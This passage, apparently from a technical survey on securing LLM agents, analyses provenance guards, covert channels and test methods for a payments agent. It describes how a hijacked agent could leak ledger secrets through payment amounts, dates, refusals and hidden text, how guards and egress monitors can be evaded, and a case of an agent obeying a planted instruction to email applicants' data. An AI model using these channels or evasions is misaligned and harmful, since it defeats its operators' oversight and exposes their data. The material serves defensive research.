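The evaluation consists of three hand-built scenarios, one for each feature that ARM adds to a simple baseline, which accepts any value that appears in the agent's earlier tool calls. One scenario tests the refusal links, another passes a stranger's text through a formatting tool, and the third uses the contact lookup with an untrusted email address. ARM blocked all three attacks and the baseline blocked none. This shows that the features do what they were built for, but not how often ARM would block legitimate work or how it would perform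 on a standard benchmark.

The refusal scenario is also weaker than it looks. The agent requests a protected system file, is refused, and tries to email an outsider that the file exists. But the rule behind the refusal checks only the file's path, so the request would have been refused even if the file didn't exist. The agent's claim is a guess, and the refusal supports it only by showing that the rule exists.

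Chinaei doesn't claim full noninterference for ARM and excludes timing and other implicit flows, arguing that nobody can fully track influence through a model's hidden reasoning.

### How long the mark should last

ARM links a refusal only to the next call. Chinaei acknowledges that this can miss an attack that waits or takes several steps, but expects most planted instructions to have the agent probe and send in quick succession. That may be true of attacks written without ARM in mind, but an attacker who knows the rule can have the agent make a harmless call right after the refusal, so that the harmful call that follows isn't linked to it.

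Read literally, the published procedure is much stricter than this. It refuses the linked call whatever that call does, then links the new refusal to the next call, so a single refusal would block everything the agent tried for the rest of the session. Chinaei expects some delayed attacks to get through, so the prototype presumably makes exceptions that the procedure leaves out.

In principle, the mark should last as long as the model's context contains the refusal or anything the model wrote after seeing it, because any of that text can influence a later call. Notes and summaries written during that time should also keep the mark.

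The cost rises quickly. Suppose a fraction q of an honest agent's calls meet a refusal, independently of one another, and each refusal marks the next w calls. The share of calls that carry a mark is:

1 − (1 − q)ʷ

If the guard refuses 5% of calls, a mark that lasts for one call affects 5% of calls, one that lasts for five calls affects 23%, and one that lasts for 20 calls affects 64%. These figures leave out any further refusals that the marks cause.

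This is label creep again. In an example from University of Washington course material on HiStar, a web server collects a secrecy tag from every user whose files it reads, until it can't communicate with anybody.

A long-lasting mark is practical if it blocks only the calls that matter. The mark can work like any other secrecy label and take the level of the record the agent requested. After a refusal about the payroll, the accounts agent could still search the registry and pay the supplier that the employee named, but it could not email anyone outside the firm without a release. The timing of the payment could still carry a signal, but the agent's specification already excludes timing signals.

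### Comparing the repairs

A mark tracks a refusal's influence after the refusal reaches the agent. Four other repairs reduce what the agent can learn from the guard's answer or do with it.

| Repair | What it closes | What still gets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same reply to every refused or failed request | Clues about whether a record exists and what kind it is | The fact that the request failed | The agent can't tell a typing mistake from a ban, so it corrects fewer honest errors |
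| End the task at the first refusal | Any further action based on the refusal | Whether the task finished, and one more answer each time someone restarts it | One false alarm loses the whole task |
| Fix the plan before the agent reads any data | New actions prompted by data or by a refusal | Choices between branches already in the plan, and timing | The agent can't add a step when it discovers that it needs one |
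| Limit the number of refusals | Long series of probes | Every answer up to the limit | An honest agent that makes several mistakes has to stop |

**Uniform replies** work best if the guard also separates refusals that depend on data from those that don't. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes short programs and a compiler checks them before they run. The compiler's only input is the code, so its error messages can't reveal what a secret file contains, and the agent can safely read them and try again. In customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 8% of programs needed another attempt.

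An error while the program runs, by contrast, may depend on a secret. TACIT turns such errors into ordinary values, which a program can wrap as classified. The agent then sees the same redacted text whether the step worked or failed. Across 131 trials with each of two models, no secret text appeared in the agent's output. But the trials checked only for the text of the secrets, so they provide little evidence about indirect signals, and Odersky and colleagues do not cover timing or termination. The agents did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls on the customer-service tasks and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

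Costa and colleagues' formal design aborts the run when a call fails the policy check. This is practical only if false alarms are rare. In Girrens and Wang's system, where the planner gets a single attempt, label checks cut completed work by almost half, mainly because of rejected plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL's fixed plans affect task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four helper agents. Across five models, the completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower with CaMeL than without it. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it was 13.4 points lower. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the drop comes from its structure and not from blocked calls. Most failures happened because the plan couldn't change once the agent had seen the data. In some runs, a helper couldn't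 find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

When several agents work together, each one also needs protection from the others' data. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the main agent put text from a database into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, followed an instruction planted in the database, and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider, even though both agents were following CaMeL's rules. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's planner never sees the data. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

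A planner can still learn from failed attempts without revealing real secrets if it makes those attempts on fake data. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, practises each plan in an artificial environment until it works, then runs it in the real one. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its label checks on, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on.

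Rehearsal accounts for only part of that difference, because Randori's planner may also endorse untrusted data in advance. With the two other models tested, removing that permission cut completion by about 10 to 13 points. The permission also let attacks succeed in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Rehearsal doesn't trigger label errors, so a plan that works in rehearsal can still fail the label checks on real data.

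A limit on refusals is easy to add, but the right number depends on how many bits each refusal carries and how often legitimate work triggers one. The guard should count refusals for each employee's request and keep the count across conversations. Otherwise, an agent can get more attempts by starting a new conversation.

The accounts agent can easily combine several of these repairs. The guard gives one reply, "not available", for both missing and protected records, and writes the real reason in a log for the employee. The log entries keep the labels of the calls they describe, because otherwise an agent could launder a stranger's text by reading the log as trusted data. After three refusals, the task goes back to the employee. An even simpler repair for the early-payment leak is to have the employee choose the payment date on the form before the agent opens the ledger.

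## Finding and measuring covert channels

Having the employee set the payment date before the agent opens the ledger follows a rule more than fifty years old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. A firm has the same confinement problem with an agent whose model is hostile or hijacked, because the agent has to read the ledger but suppliers must not learn what is in it.

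Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can open later. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill it issues, since the owner gets a copy, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the changes in speed.

Lampson's remedy, called masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. For example, if the customer works out the bill in advance, the program can't hide anything in it. Masking can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also suggested limiting how much each channel can carry, for customers who can accept some leakage.

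The accounts agent's specification also allows some leakage through timing, refusals and the order of calls. That is reasonable only if the builder knows roughly how much information leaks this way.

### Storage and timing channels

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for rating secure computers, divides covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one program changes something stored and another program reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program changes how quickly the system responds to another.

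Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish storage channels from timing channels by what the receiver sees. A storage channel gives different responses that take the same time, while a timing channel gives the same response after different delays. If an agent asks for a shared file and the answer is either "free" or "in use", the answer is a storage channel. If the file always opens but sometimes takes longer, the delay is a timing channel. Giving every request the same reply closes the storage channel but leaves the timing channel open.

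### The shared resource matrix

Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer proposed the shared resource matrix, a systematic way to search for channels. Its rows are properties of resources that several programs share, such as the size of a file, and its columns are the operations the system offers. Each cell records whether the operation can alter the property, observe it, or both.

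A row is a possible storage channel if a program that knows a secret can change the property, a program that shouldn't know the secret can observe that property, and the two can coordinate when to send and when to look. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs some kind of clock.

For an agent, it is easier to use the parties as columns. Suppose the firm also has a purchasing agent, which may email suppliers but can't read the ledger.

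| Shared property | Accounts agent, which has read the ledger | Purchasing agent | Supplier | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message attached to a payment | Alters | – | Observes | Storage |
| Amount of a payment | Alters | – | Observes | Storage |
| Whether a payment arrives | Alters | – | Observes | Storage |
| Day a payment arrives | Alters, unless the employee sets it | – | Observes | Timing |
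| Account that receives the payment | – | – | Observes | None, because the guard reads it from the registry |
| Names of saved notes | Alters and observes | Observes | Observes indirectly | Storage |
| Refusals left, if the agents share one limit | Alters and observes | Alters and observes | Observes indirectly | Storage |
| Response time of the registry | Alters and observes | Alters and observes | Observes indirectly | Timing |

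The indirect entries come from a second pass through the matrix. The purchasing agent can see the notes' names, and the supplier can read the purchasing agent's emails, so the names can influence what the supplier reads. Kemmerer's method repeats this step until it adds no new entries. A builder who looked only at direct contact between the accounts agent and the supplier would miss the notes, the refusal limit and the registry.

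The matrix also shows an oversight in the specification. Its clause on secrets covers only emails, and its exclusions don't mention the content of payments. An agent that has read the ledger could therefore write the bank balance in a payment's message, or encode it in the last few digits of the amount. The guard should apply the secrets clause to payments too.

A matrix can't reveal a channel through a property that nobody listed. For an agent, the list should include error messages, file names and sizes, counters, queues, and anything that slows down under load.

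### Official limits on leakage

The 1985 criteria include guidance on how fast a covert channel may be:

| Rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | High, and inappropriate in a system that anyone calls secure |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments |
| Possibly more than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, wherever possible |

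The Department of Defense chose the top figure because many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second. It chose the lower figures because many slow channels were built deep into the design of shared computers, and closing them would have slowed down legitimate users.

These limits protect large secrets better than small ones. At the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second, a one-megabyte document takes about 93 days to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes. Even at the auditing threshold of 1 bit in 10 seconds, the key leaks in 43 minutes. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, which is 13.3 bits, so it leaks in 14 seconds at 1 bit per second.

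### Why capacity can mislead

Engineers usually describe a channel by its capacity, the highest average rate at which it can carry information reliably. For a noiseless channel, Moskowitz and Kang give Claude Shannon's definition, which is essentially:

C = lim (log₂ N(t) / t) as t → ∞

N(t) is the number of different messages the sender could transmit in time t. Because the definition concerns the long run, it can hide what happens in the first few minutes.

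Their example is a channel that carries one bit each time, but takes twice as long with every use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After n uses, the sender has transmitted n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is:

C = lim (n / (2ⁿ − 1)) = 0 as n → ∞

A channel with zero capacity can still deliver 4 bits without error in its first 15 ticks. A guard could easily create such a channel by doubling the agent's waiting time after each request. If the first wait is one minute and each answer reveals one bit, the agent learns 4 bits in 15 minutes.

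Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It has three parts:

- **Length:** how many bits the secret contains.
- **Time:** how quickly the message would have to arrive to do harm.
- **Fidelity:** how accurate it would have to be.

They leave the limits to whoever runs the system, since the right values depend on the secret. The accounts department might decide that no supplier should be able to learn 10 bits about the bank balance within a month with more than 90% accuracy. If the balance is always below a million euros, it has 1,000 possible values to the nearest thousand, or just under 10 bits, so this limit would protect it at that level of detail. The time limit would be much longer for an encryption key that the firm uses for years.

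### Counting an agent's choices

If an observer can distinguish k outcomes of a call, the call carries at most log₂ k bits. An allow-or-deny outcome therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a free choice among 8 permitted recipients carries at most 3. If the agent can also send nothing, there are 9 outcomes and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits.

The limit depends on who is watching. Someone who can see all eight mailboxes can learn 3 bits from each message. A supplier that sees only its own mailbox learns at most 1 bit, which is whether a message arrived.

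The maximum for a group of agents is:

total bits = agents × calls per agent × log₂ k

Suppose ten agents each send 50 messages a day and choose freely among 8 recipients. Each choice can convey 3 bits, so together the agents can convey 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 bits a day, enough for almost six 256-bit keys. This is about one bit a minute, less than a fifth of the rate at which the 1985 criteria recommend auditing a channel. If an observer could see only whether the guard allowed each call, the total would be 500 bits a day, or almost two keys.

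These totals assume that the agents coordinate. If each one leaks the same part of a key, the observer learns no more than it would from one agent. The limit is still the right starting point for a hostile model, since copies of one model may well divide a task in the same way without communicating.

Averages from normal operation can understate the risk. If a guard refuses 5% of an honest agent's calls, each outcome carries only about 0.29 bits, because an observer can usually guess it. But a hostile agent can make forbidden requests half the time and send a full bit with each outcome. The builder should therefore use the maximum of one bit per call.

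### Setting a budget for the accounts agent

The same arithmetic shows which parts of a payment can carry the most hidden information. Suppose the bank accepts a 140-character message using an alphabet of 64 symbols, the employee's maximum is €1,000, and the agent can pay on any of five working days.

| What the agent chooses | Possible outcomes | Maximum bits per payment | How to reduce it to zero |
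|---|---|---|---|
| The message | 64¹⁴⁰ | 840 | The guard fills in the request's reference number |
| The amount, in whole cents | 100,000 | 16.6 | The employee enters the exact amount |
| The day | 5 | 2.3 | The employee sets the date |
| Whether to pay | 2 | 1 | Nothing the guard can do, because it can't force a payment |

One payment message could hold more than three encryption keys. Even without a message, the amount and day of the payment together carry almost 19 bits, enough to reveal a bank balance below €500,000 to the nearest euro. A supplier colluding with the agent would have to accept an underpaid invoice, but might be willing to do so for that information.

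With all three repairs in place, the agent can only choose whether to pay. Ten requests to pay one supplier then carry at most 10 bits, which is still enough to reveal the balance to the nearest thousand euros. The firm can reduce this further by limiting how many payments the agent may miss. If an employee takes over after the first missed payment, ten requests can produce only 11 patterns, because the agent misses either none of the payments or exactly one. The supplier then learns at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. This limit rarely affects an honest agent, which should seldom miss a payment.

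The safe size of a leakage budget depends on the secret. An attacker who learns 64 bits of a random 256-bit key still has to search 2¹⁹² possibilities, but one who learns 10 bits of a four-digit PIN has only about ten left to try. The accounts agent doesn't need keys or PINs, so the guard's process should hold them and the agent should never read them.

Some guards track total disclosure in units other than bits. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, present a protocol for agents that share private information, such as when someone is free for a meeting. It estimates how much each message would help an attacker infer the secret and adds that amount to a running total. Each message must stay within both a limit for that event and a cumulative budget, because messages that are harmless individually can reveal a secret together.

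An estimate of risk reflects a message's meaning better than a count of possible outcomes, since two messages of equal length can reveal very different amounts. But the estimate may be wrong, especially for a message written to distort it. Counting outcomes gives an upper limit on what the agent can reveal, whatever it means by its choices, although the count also includes an honest agent's choices that conveyed nothing. For a payment, which has few fields, counting is easy and more reliable than estimating.

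### Blurring the clock

Engineers who couldn't remove a timing channel tried to make it slower or noisier. One of the fastest timing channels was in computers with several processors that shared a bus, the connection to memory. A program with secret data could send a 1 by flooding the bus with requests, or a 0 by leaving it idle. A program on another processor could read the signal by timing its own requests. This channel carried more than 1,000 bits per second.

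At Digital Equipment Corporation, Wei-Ming Hu developed a defence called fuzzy time for the company's VAX security kernel, which ran several isolated systems on one machine. Fuzzy time reduced the accuracy of every clock a program could use, including indirect clocks such as the moment when a disk finished reading. The kernel held back these events and delivered them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. A receiver could then take only about 50 readings per second, and the sender couldn't tell when they happened.

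Hu reported that this reduced the bus channel to less than 10 bits per second. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, found that this figure came from an attack the developers built and timed themselves. Such a test gives only a lower limit on a channel's capacity, because it shows that at least one method reaches that rate but doesn't rule out a faster one.

Gray tried to calculate the true capacity but couldn't, because even for a tenth of a second the calculation involved finding the best probability distribution over 2¹⁰⁰ possible input sequences. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, though not necessarily through the bus.

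Fuzzy time used 5–6% of the processor's capacity in the developers' benchmarks. Gray points out other drawbacks that this figure doesn't include. Programs lose access to an accurate clock, which may rule out real-time work, and disk and network requests and their replies must each wait for the next tick. The developers didn't report how much this slowed responses.

An agent's guard can similarly limit access to clocks by removing exact times from tool results and delivering results in batches. This helps when one agent tries to signal another by slowing down the registry. It doesn't help against a supplier, who can rely on calendar dates instead.

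### The NRL Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory faced a different timing problem. A low-clearance system often has to send messages to a high-clearance system, and it needs acknowledgements so it can resend lost messages. But the high-clearance system can leak secrets by varying how quickly it acknowledges each message.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, placed a trusted device between the two systems. The Pump works as follows:

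1. The low system sends a message, and the Pump stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump acknowledges the message itself, after a random delay.
3. The high system collects the message from the buffer when it is ready and sends its own acknowledgement to the Pump.
4. The Pump keeps a moving average of the high system's recent response times and uses it to set the average length of the random delays.

The last step keeps the low system from filling the buffer. If the buffer were full, the Pump would have to wait for the high system before accepting another message, and the high system could again use the delay to signal. Because the average covers many messages, one slow response hardly changes it. A hostile high system can still change the average, but only by slowing many responses, which also slows its signal.

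Without these protections, the worst-case capacity is 1/d, where d is the shortest time an acknowledgement can take. With a buffer that holds n messages, the Pump reduces it to:

C < 1 / (n × d)

If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit drops from 100 bits per second to 1. Honest systems lose almost no speed, because the Pump's delays match the high system's existing pace. Limiting the rate of acknowledgements to satisfy the 1985 criteria would slow honest traffic as well.

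Kang and Moskowitz derived the limit by considering three strategies for a hostile high system. They didn't fully analyse the third, signalling through the moving average itself, but judged that the limit should hold there too. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later modelled the Pump, in certain situations, as a communication system with feedback.

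The same idea works for the accounts agent's receipts. If the agent confirms to a supplier that an invoice has arrived, the delay might depend on what the agent read in the ledger first. A simple mail program can instead send the confirmation as soon as it has stored the invoice, before the agent sees it, so the receipt carries no information about the firm's finances.

### Adding noise and fixing the rate

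Moskowitz and Kang express the options for reducing a channel's capacity in a single formula:

C = max [ (H(X) − H(X | Y)) / E(T) ]

H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about the signal X before receiving anything, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after receiving the output Y. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits Y reveals about X. E(T) is the average time per signal. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose its signals. A defender can lower the capacity by adding noise, which increases H(X | Y), or by slowing the channel, which increases E(T).

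Noise that weakens a covert channel tends to hurt honest users too. Moskowitz and Kang examine a database in which an update goes ahead only if every other user's copy accepts it, so a hostile user can signal by refusing. Random refusals by the others help hide the signal. With 13 other users who each refuse 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But at that refusal rate, an honest update in a database with no hostile user needs almost five attempts on average. A provenance guard that refused good calls at random would cause similar delays.

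Sending output at a fixed rate slows the channel and makes the timing independent of the agent. If the firm sends all its payments every Friday at noon, sorted by invoice number, neither the time nor the order reveals what the agent read. An invoice that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. But a supplier can still see that a payment is missing. Computer networks solve this by sending dummy messages in empty slots, but a firm can't send dummy payments.

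### An egress monitor for agents

It is much harder to count the outcomes of free text. An agent that writes an ordinary email can choose among an enormous number of wordings, and any of those choices might carry a hidden message. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor for this problem, published in May 2026. It assumes that the agent is already compromised but that the program around it is not. Every outgoing message passes through one checkpoint:

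1. **Normalise the message.** The monitor removes variations that carry no meaning for the reader, such as hidden formatting or the order of fields in structured data. Stricter stages also standardise spacing and word choice.
2. **Charge the destination's budget.** The monitor estimates how many hidden bits the message could contain and deducts them from an allowance for that destination. The allowance refills at a fixed rate. When it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.
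3. **Control the timing.** At its strictest setting, the monitor releases messages at a fixed pace.

Images and audio go through separate filters. Media with a valid signature from an approved program skip the filters, because Metere considers it impossible to tell reliably whether an ordinary-sounding recording contains hidden data. A signature helps only if the program that requested it is trustworthy, so a hijacked program with signing rights can send anything until someone restarts it.

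### Measuring what remains

To test the monitor, Metere built fifteen encoders, each of which hides random bits in a message, together with decoders that try to recover them after the monitor has done its work. If X is the hidden bit and Y is the recovered bit, the remaining leak is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of hidden and recovered bits. The result is 1 if the decoder always recovers the right bit and 0 if its output is independent of the hidden bit.

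Small samples make this figure slightly too high, because random guesses seldom match the hidden bits exactly half the time. Metere therefore applies the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts an amount that depends on the size of the sample. With two possible values on each side and N recovered bits, it is:

1 / (2N ln 2)

For 1,000 bits, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

| Setting or channel | Result |
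|---|---|
| Text, default setting | Average capacity reduced by 60.2% |
| Text, every stage enforced | Capacity reduced by 100% |
| All fifteen encoders, at the strict settings | Fourteen reduced to zero, one limited to 3 bits per image |

The default setting changes only details that no reader would miss. Four kinds of text channel kept their full capacity at that setting, although the monitor flagged every attempt. The strict setting closed them, but the text tests don't show how much legitimate writing it would alter or delay.

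The remaining 3 bits come from a visible property of images that the monitor can't remove without ruining the picture. The monitor rounds this property to one of eight levels, which limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Metere also acknowledges that one bit always gets through, because an agent can choose whether to send a message.

Gray's objection to the fuzzy-time measurements also applies here. Metere chose the fifteen encoders, so a result of zero shows only that those encoders failed against the monitor and places no limit on other channels. In the image tests, a mild filter reduced data recovery from one hiding place to chance but left a neighbouring one fully readable. Metere's default filter closes both, but an attacker who moved the data one step further could recover all of it. Metere accepts this because a stronger filter would start to damage the picture visibly.

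The timing result has a similar limitation. Rounding the release times left about a fifth of the channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed the channel when the agent sent messages quickly, but an agent that deliberately skipped some of its slots could still signal through the gaps. The monitor can prevent this by filling the empty slots with dummy messages, but it doesn't do so by default.

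The firm could run the purchasing agent's emails to suppliers through a monitor like this one, but restricting what the agent writes sets a firmer limit. If the agent must choose one of 20 approved templates, and the program fills in the blanks from the order itself, the agent can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits through the text of each email. This limit also covers encodings that nobody has thought of yet. The choice of recipient and the time of sending still need separate limits.

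## Testing the guard and reading its scores

A guard that refuses every call stops every attack, so a useless guard can get a perfect security score. A perfect score can also come from weak attacks, or from testers supplying labels that the guard could not have worked out itself. A reviewer of the accounts agent needs tests that tell these cases apart and needs to know how much they can conclude when no attacks succeed.

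### A test plan for the accounts agent

The easiest tests to run don't use a language model. A script issues tool calls in a set order, and the tester compares the guard's decisions with the specification. Each labelling rule has two test cases that differ in one respect. The guard should allow only one of them, so it can't pass by refusing both. In the cases below, all the emails go to a supplier.

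| Rule | The guard should refuse | The guard should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Joined labels | An email that quotes an invoice number and the bank balance | An email that quotes only the invoice number, before the agent has opened the ledger |
| Storage | An email with a bank balance from yesterday's note | An email with a delivery date from yesterday's note |
| Missing labels | An email with text from a restored note that has lost its label | The same email when the note still has its "public" label |
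| Tool outputs | An email with a total that the calculator derived from the ledger | An email with a total that it derived from the invoice alone |
| Release | An email with a payment date that the finance director has not released | An email with the date that the director released |
| Refusals | An email sent after a refused payroll request | A payment to the named supplier after the same refusal |

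The tester should also inspect the labels themselves, because a guard can reach the right decision from a wrong label.

Next, the full agent does ordinary work that depends on outside data. It pays genuine invoices, summarises a supplier's price page for the finance director, and deals with a supplier that really has changed banks. The tester runs each task with the guard on and with it off, then compares the results to see how much the guard interferes with legitimate work.

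Other tests spread one task over several sessions, so that data has time to lose its label. The last group needs testers who have read the guard's code, its policies and its list of trusted channels. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* includes attacks written with knowledge of the guard, which planted fake confirmations in outside text. Against undefended agents, these succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 44% for blatant attacks. Attacks tailored to one guard can be weaker in general, so testers should keep the blatant ones too.

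### AgentDojo and what a reset hides

Most published guards report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in that setting. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The first version had 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairs at over 900.

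In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, then runs the agent. Ordinary code then checks in the simulated bank whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might hijack the judge too.

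The benchmark reports three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect attack success rate, and only the two utility scores expose it.

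AgentDojo starts each pair of user task and attack with fresh data and an empty memory. Suppose an agent saves a planted account number in its notes on Monday but makes no payment. The benchmark counts the attack as a failure and deletes the note, so the test doesn't show what the agent would have done on Tuesday. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, where an outsider's code runs in a visitor's browser. In a reflected attack, the website returns the code immediately, while in a stored attack it saves the code and serves it to later visitors. AgentDojo tests only the equivalent of the reflected attack.

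Newer benchmarks separate the two moments. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) does this in 486 cases:

1. The agent receives the attacker's text and may save something.
2. The tester ends the session and discards the conversation, but keeps the files and memory.
3. A new session begins with a harmless request.
4. The tester checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) also keeps the original attack text out of the later session, so any effect must come through memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents can resist direct attacks and complete their harmless tasks, yet remain vulnerable when they reuse stored data, so an attack that fails at first can still leave something harmful behind.

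The tester should therefore check both what the agent stored in the first session and what it did in the second. The length of the gap between the two seems to matter less. Louck put up to eight sessions between planting and use, and attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51–61% of the time.

### What zero successes prove

If no attack succeeds in n trials, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails here because its width is zero when the observed rate p̂ is zero, however few trials were run.

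The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates, p, are compatible with the observed rate:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Setting p̂ to zero and squaring both sides gives:

p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper limit:

p ≤ z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/(n + 3.84)

| Trials with no success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 192 | 2.0% |
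| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match PACE's adaptive test and each of Louck's laundering routes. Even with a limit of 2%, as many as 20 of every 1,000 attacks could succeed.

The number of trials can also overstate the evidence for a guard, because attacks that would have failed without it don't test it. In Li and colleagues' adaptive test, the search succeeded on 21 of the 30 targets when PACE was off. Counting only those 21 raises the limit from 11.4% to 15.5%. The effect is much larger for SPA. Girrens and Wang recorded no successes in 949 runs, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.4%, but only four attacks had succeeded with the label checks off. Counting only those four, all of which SPA stopped, gives a limit of 49%. The four attacks are also hardly independent, because they all used the same user task, which tells the agent to follow whatever a landlord's notice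 says.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and future attacks resemble the tested ones. Benchmark trials are not fully independent, because many pairs reuse the same tasks and wording. Real attacks also differ from the tested ones, because attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it. If the guard mislabels one kind of attachment and the test includes none of that kind, an attacker who finds the gap may succeed every time, however many trials the tester ran.

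### Three claims behind one score

Papers often use a single result to support three claims: that the rule is sound if the labels are correct, that the labels are correct in practice, and that the agent still does its work. Each claim needs its own evidence. The tester can check the rule by giving the guard the true origin of every value. To check the labels, the tester has the guard work out the origins itself and compares its answers with the true ones. Counting completed tasks shows whether the agent still does its work.

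| Guard | Is the rule sound, given correct labels? | Are the labels correct in practice? | Does the agent still do its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues' FIDES | Proved, and tested | Not measured; set by hand around the benchmark's attacks | Measured |
| Fan and colleagues' PACT | Proved, and tested | Measured on 20 real tools | Measured |
| Li and colleagues' PACE | Proved for a stricter version than the one tested | Tested only as part of the whole system | Measured |
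| Girrens and Wang's SPA | Barely tested, because few attacks got as far as the label checks | Assumed | Measured |
| Louck's guard | Checked in a small formal model, and tested | Assumed | Measured |
| Chinaei's ARM | Tested in three scenarios | Assumed | Not measured |
| Fei and colleagues' gate | Proved, and tested | Assumed on arrival, then tested against forgery and replay | Measured |
| Zhang and colleagues' AGATE | Tested on 153 recorded attack chains | Partly; rewritten parameters got past the data check | Partly; counted refusals of harmless actions |
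| Xu and colleagues' memory firewall | Tested | Damaged on purpose, to see what would follow | Measured for confirmed actions |

The evidence is weakest on whether the labels are correct. Fan and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They found that wrong argument roles mostly blocked harmless calls, while wrong origins mainly affected tasks that took data from the web and emailed it. But they tested perfect labels and inferred labels on different sets of scenarios, so part of the gap in results may come from harder tasks. A cleaner test would run the same scenarios with both kinds of labels and change nothing else.

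In a small sample, a single attack can also change the headline percentage noticeably. Fan and colleagues report PACT's security on two Qwen models as 96.3% in the text of their paper but 100% in the results table. With 27 attack tasks, that difference is one attack.

### Exposing a guard that blocks everything

Louck tested whether a better-tuned detector could match the new guard. A language model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for malice, and the detector blocked any memory that scored above a threshold.

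| Threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0, the detector has a perfect security score but is useless. CaMeL, a serious design, had the same problem when Li and colleagues ran it on AgentDyn. With two of their three models, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

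The tester can easily add a row to each results table for a dummy guard that refuses every call. An agent should complete far more work under any real guard than under the dummy. The tester should also report separate scores for tasks that need outside data, because a guard could keep a respectable average by allowing every read-only task and blocking every payment.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal. Newer models may resist the standard attack without a guard. The tester therefore needs to run the same attacks with no guard to see how often they succeed.

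Ablations show which components of a guard stop attacks. When Louck removed origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense. Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither security nor the amount of work completed, as one would expect of a part meant for auditing. Fei and colleagues removed each of their gate's three checks in turn, and each time a different attack got through.

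Removing one part at a time can mislead if two parts stop the same attacks, because each then seems unnecessary. Li and colleagues avoided this by testing every combination of PACE's three components. In two of their benchmarks, no attack succeeded even with all three off, so those benchmarks could not show which component mattered.

### What adaptive attacks found

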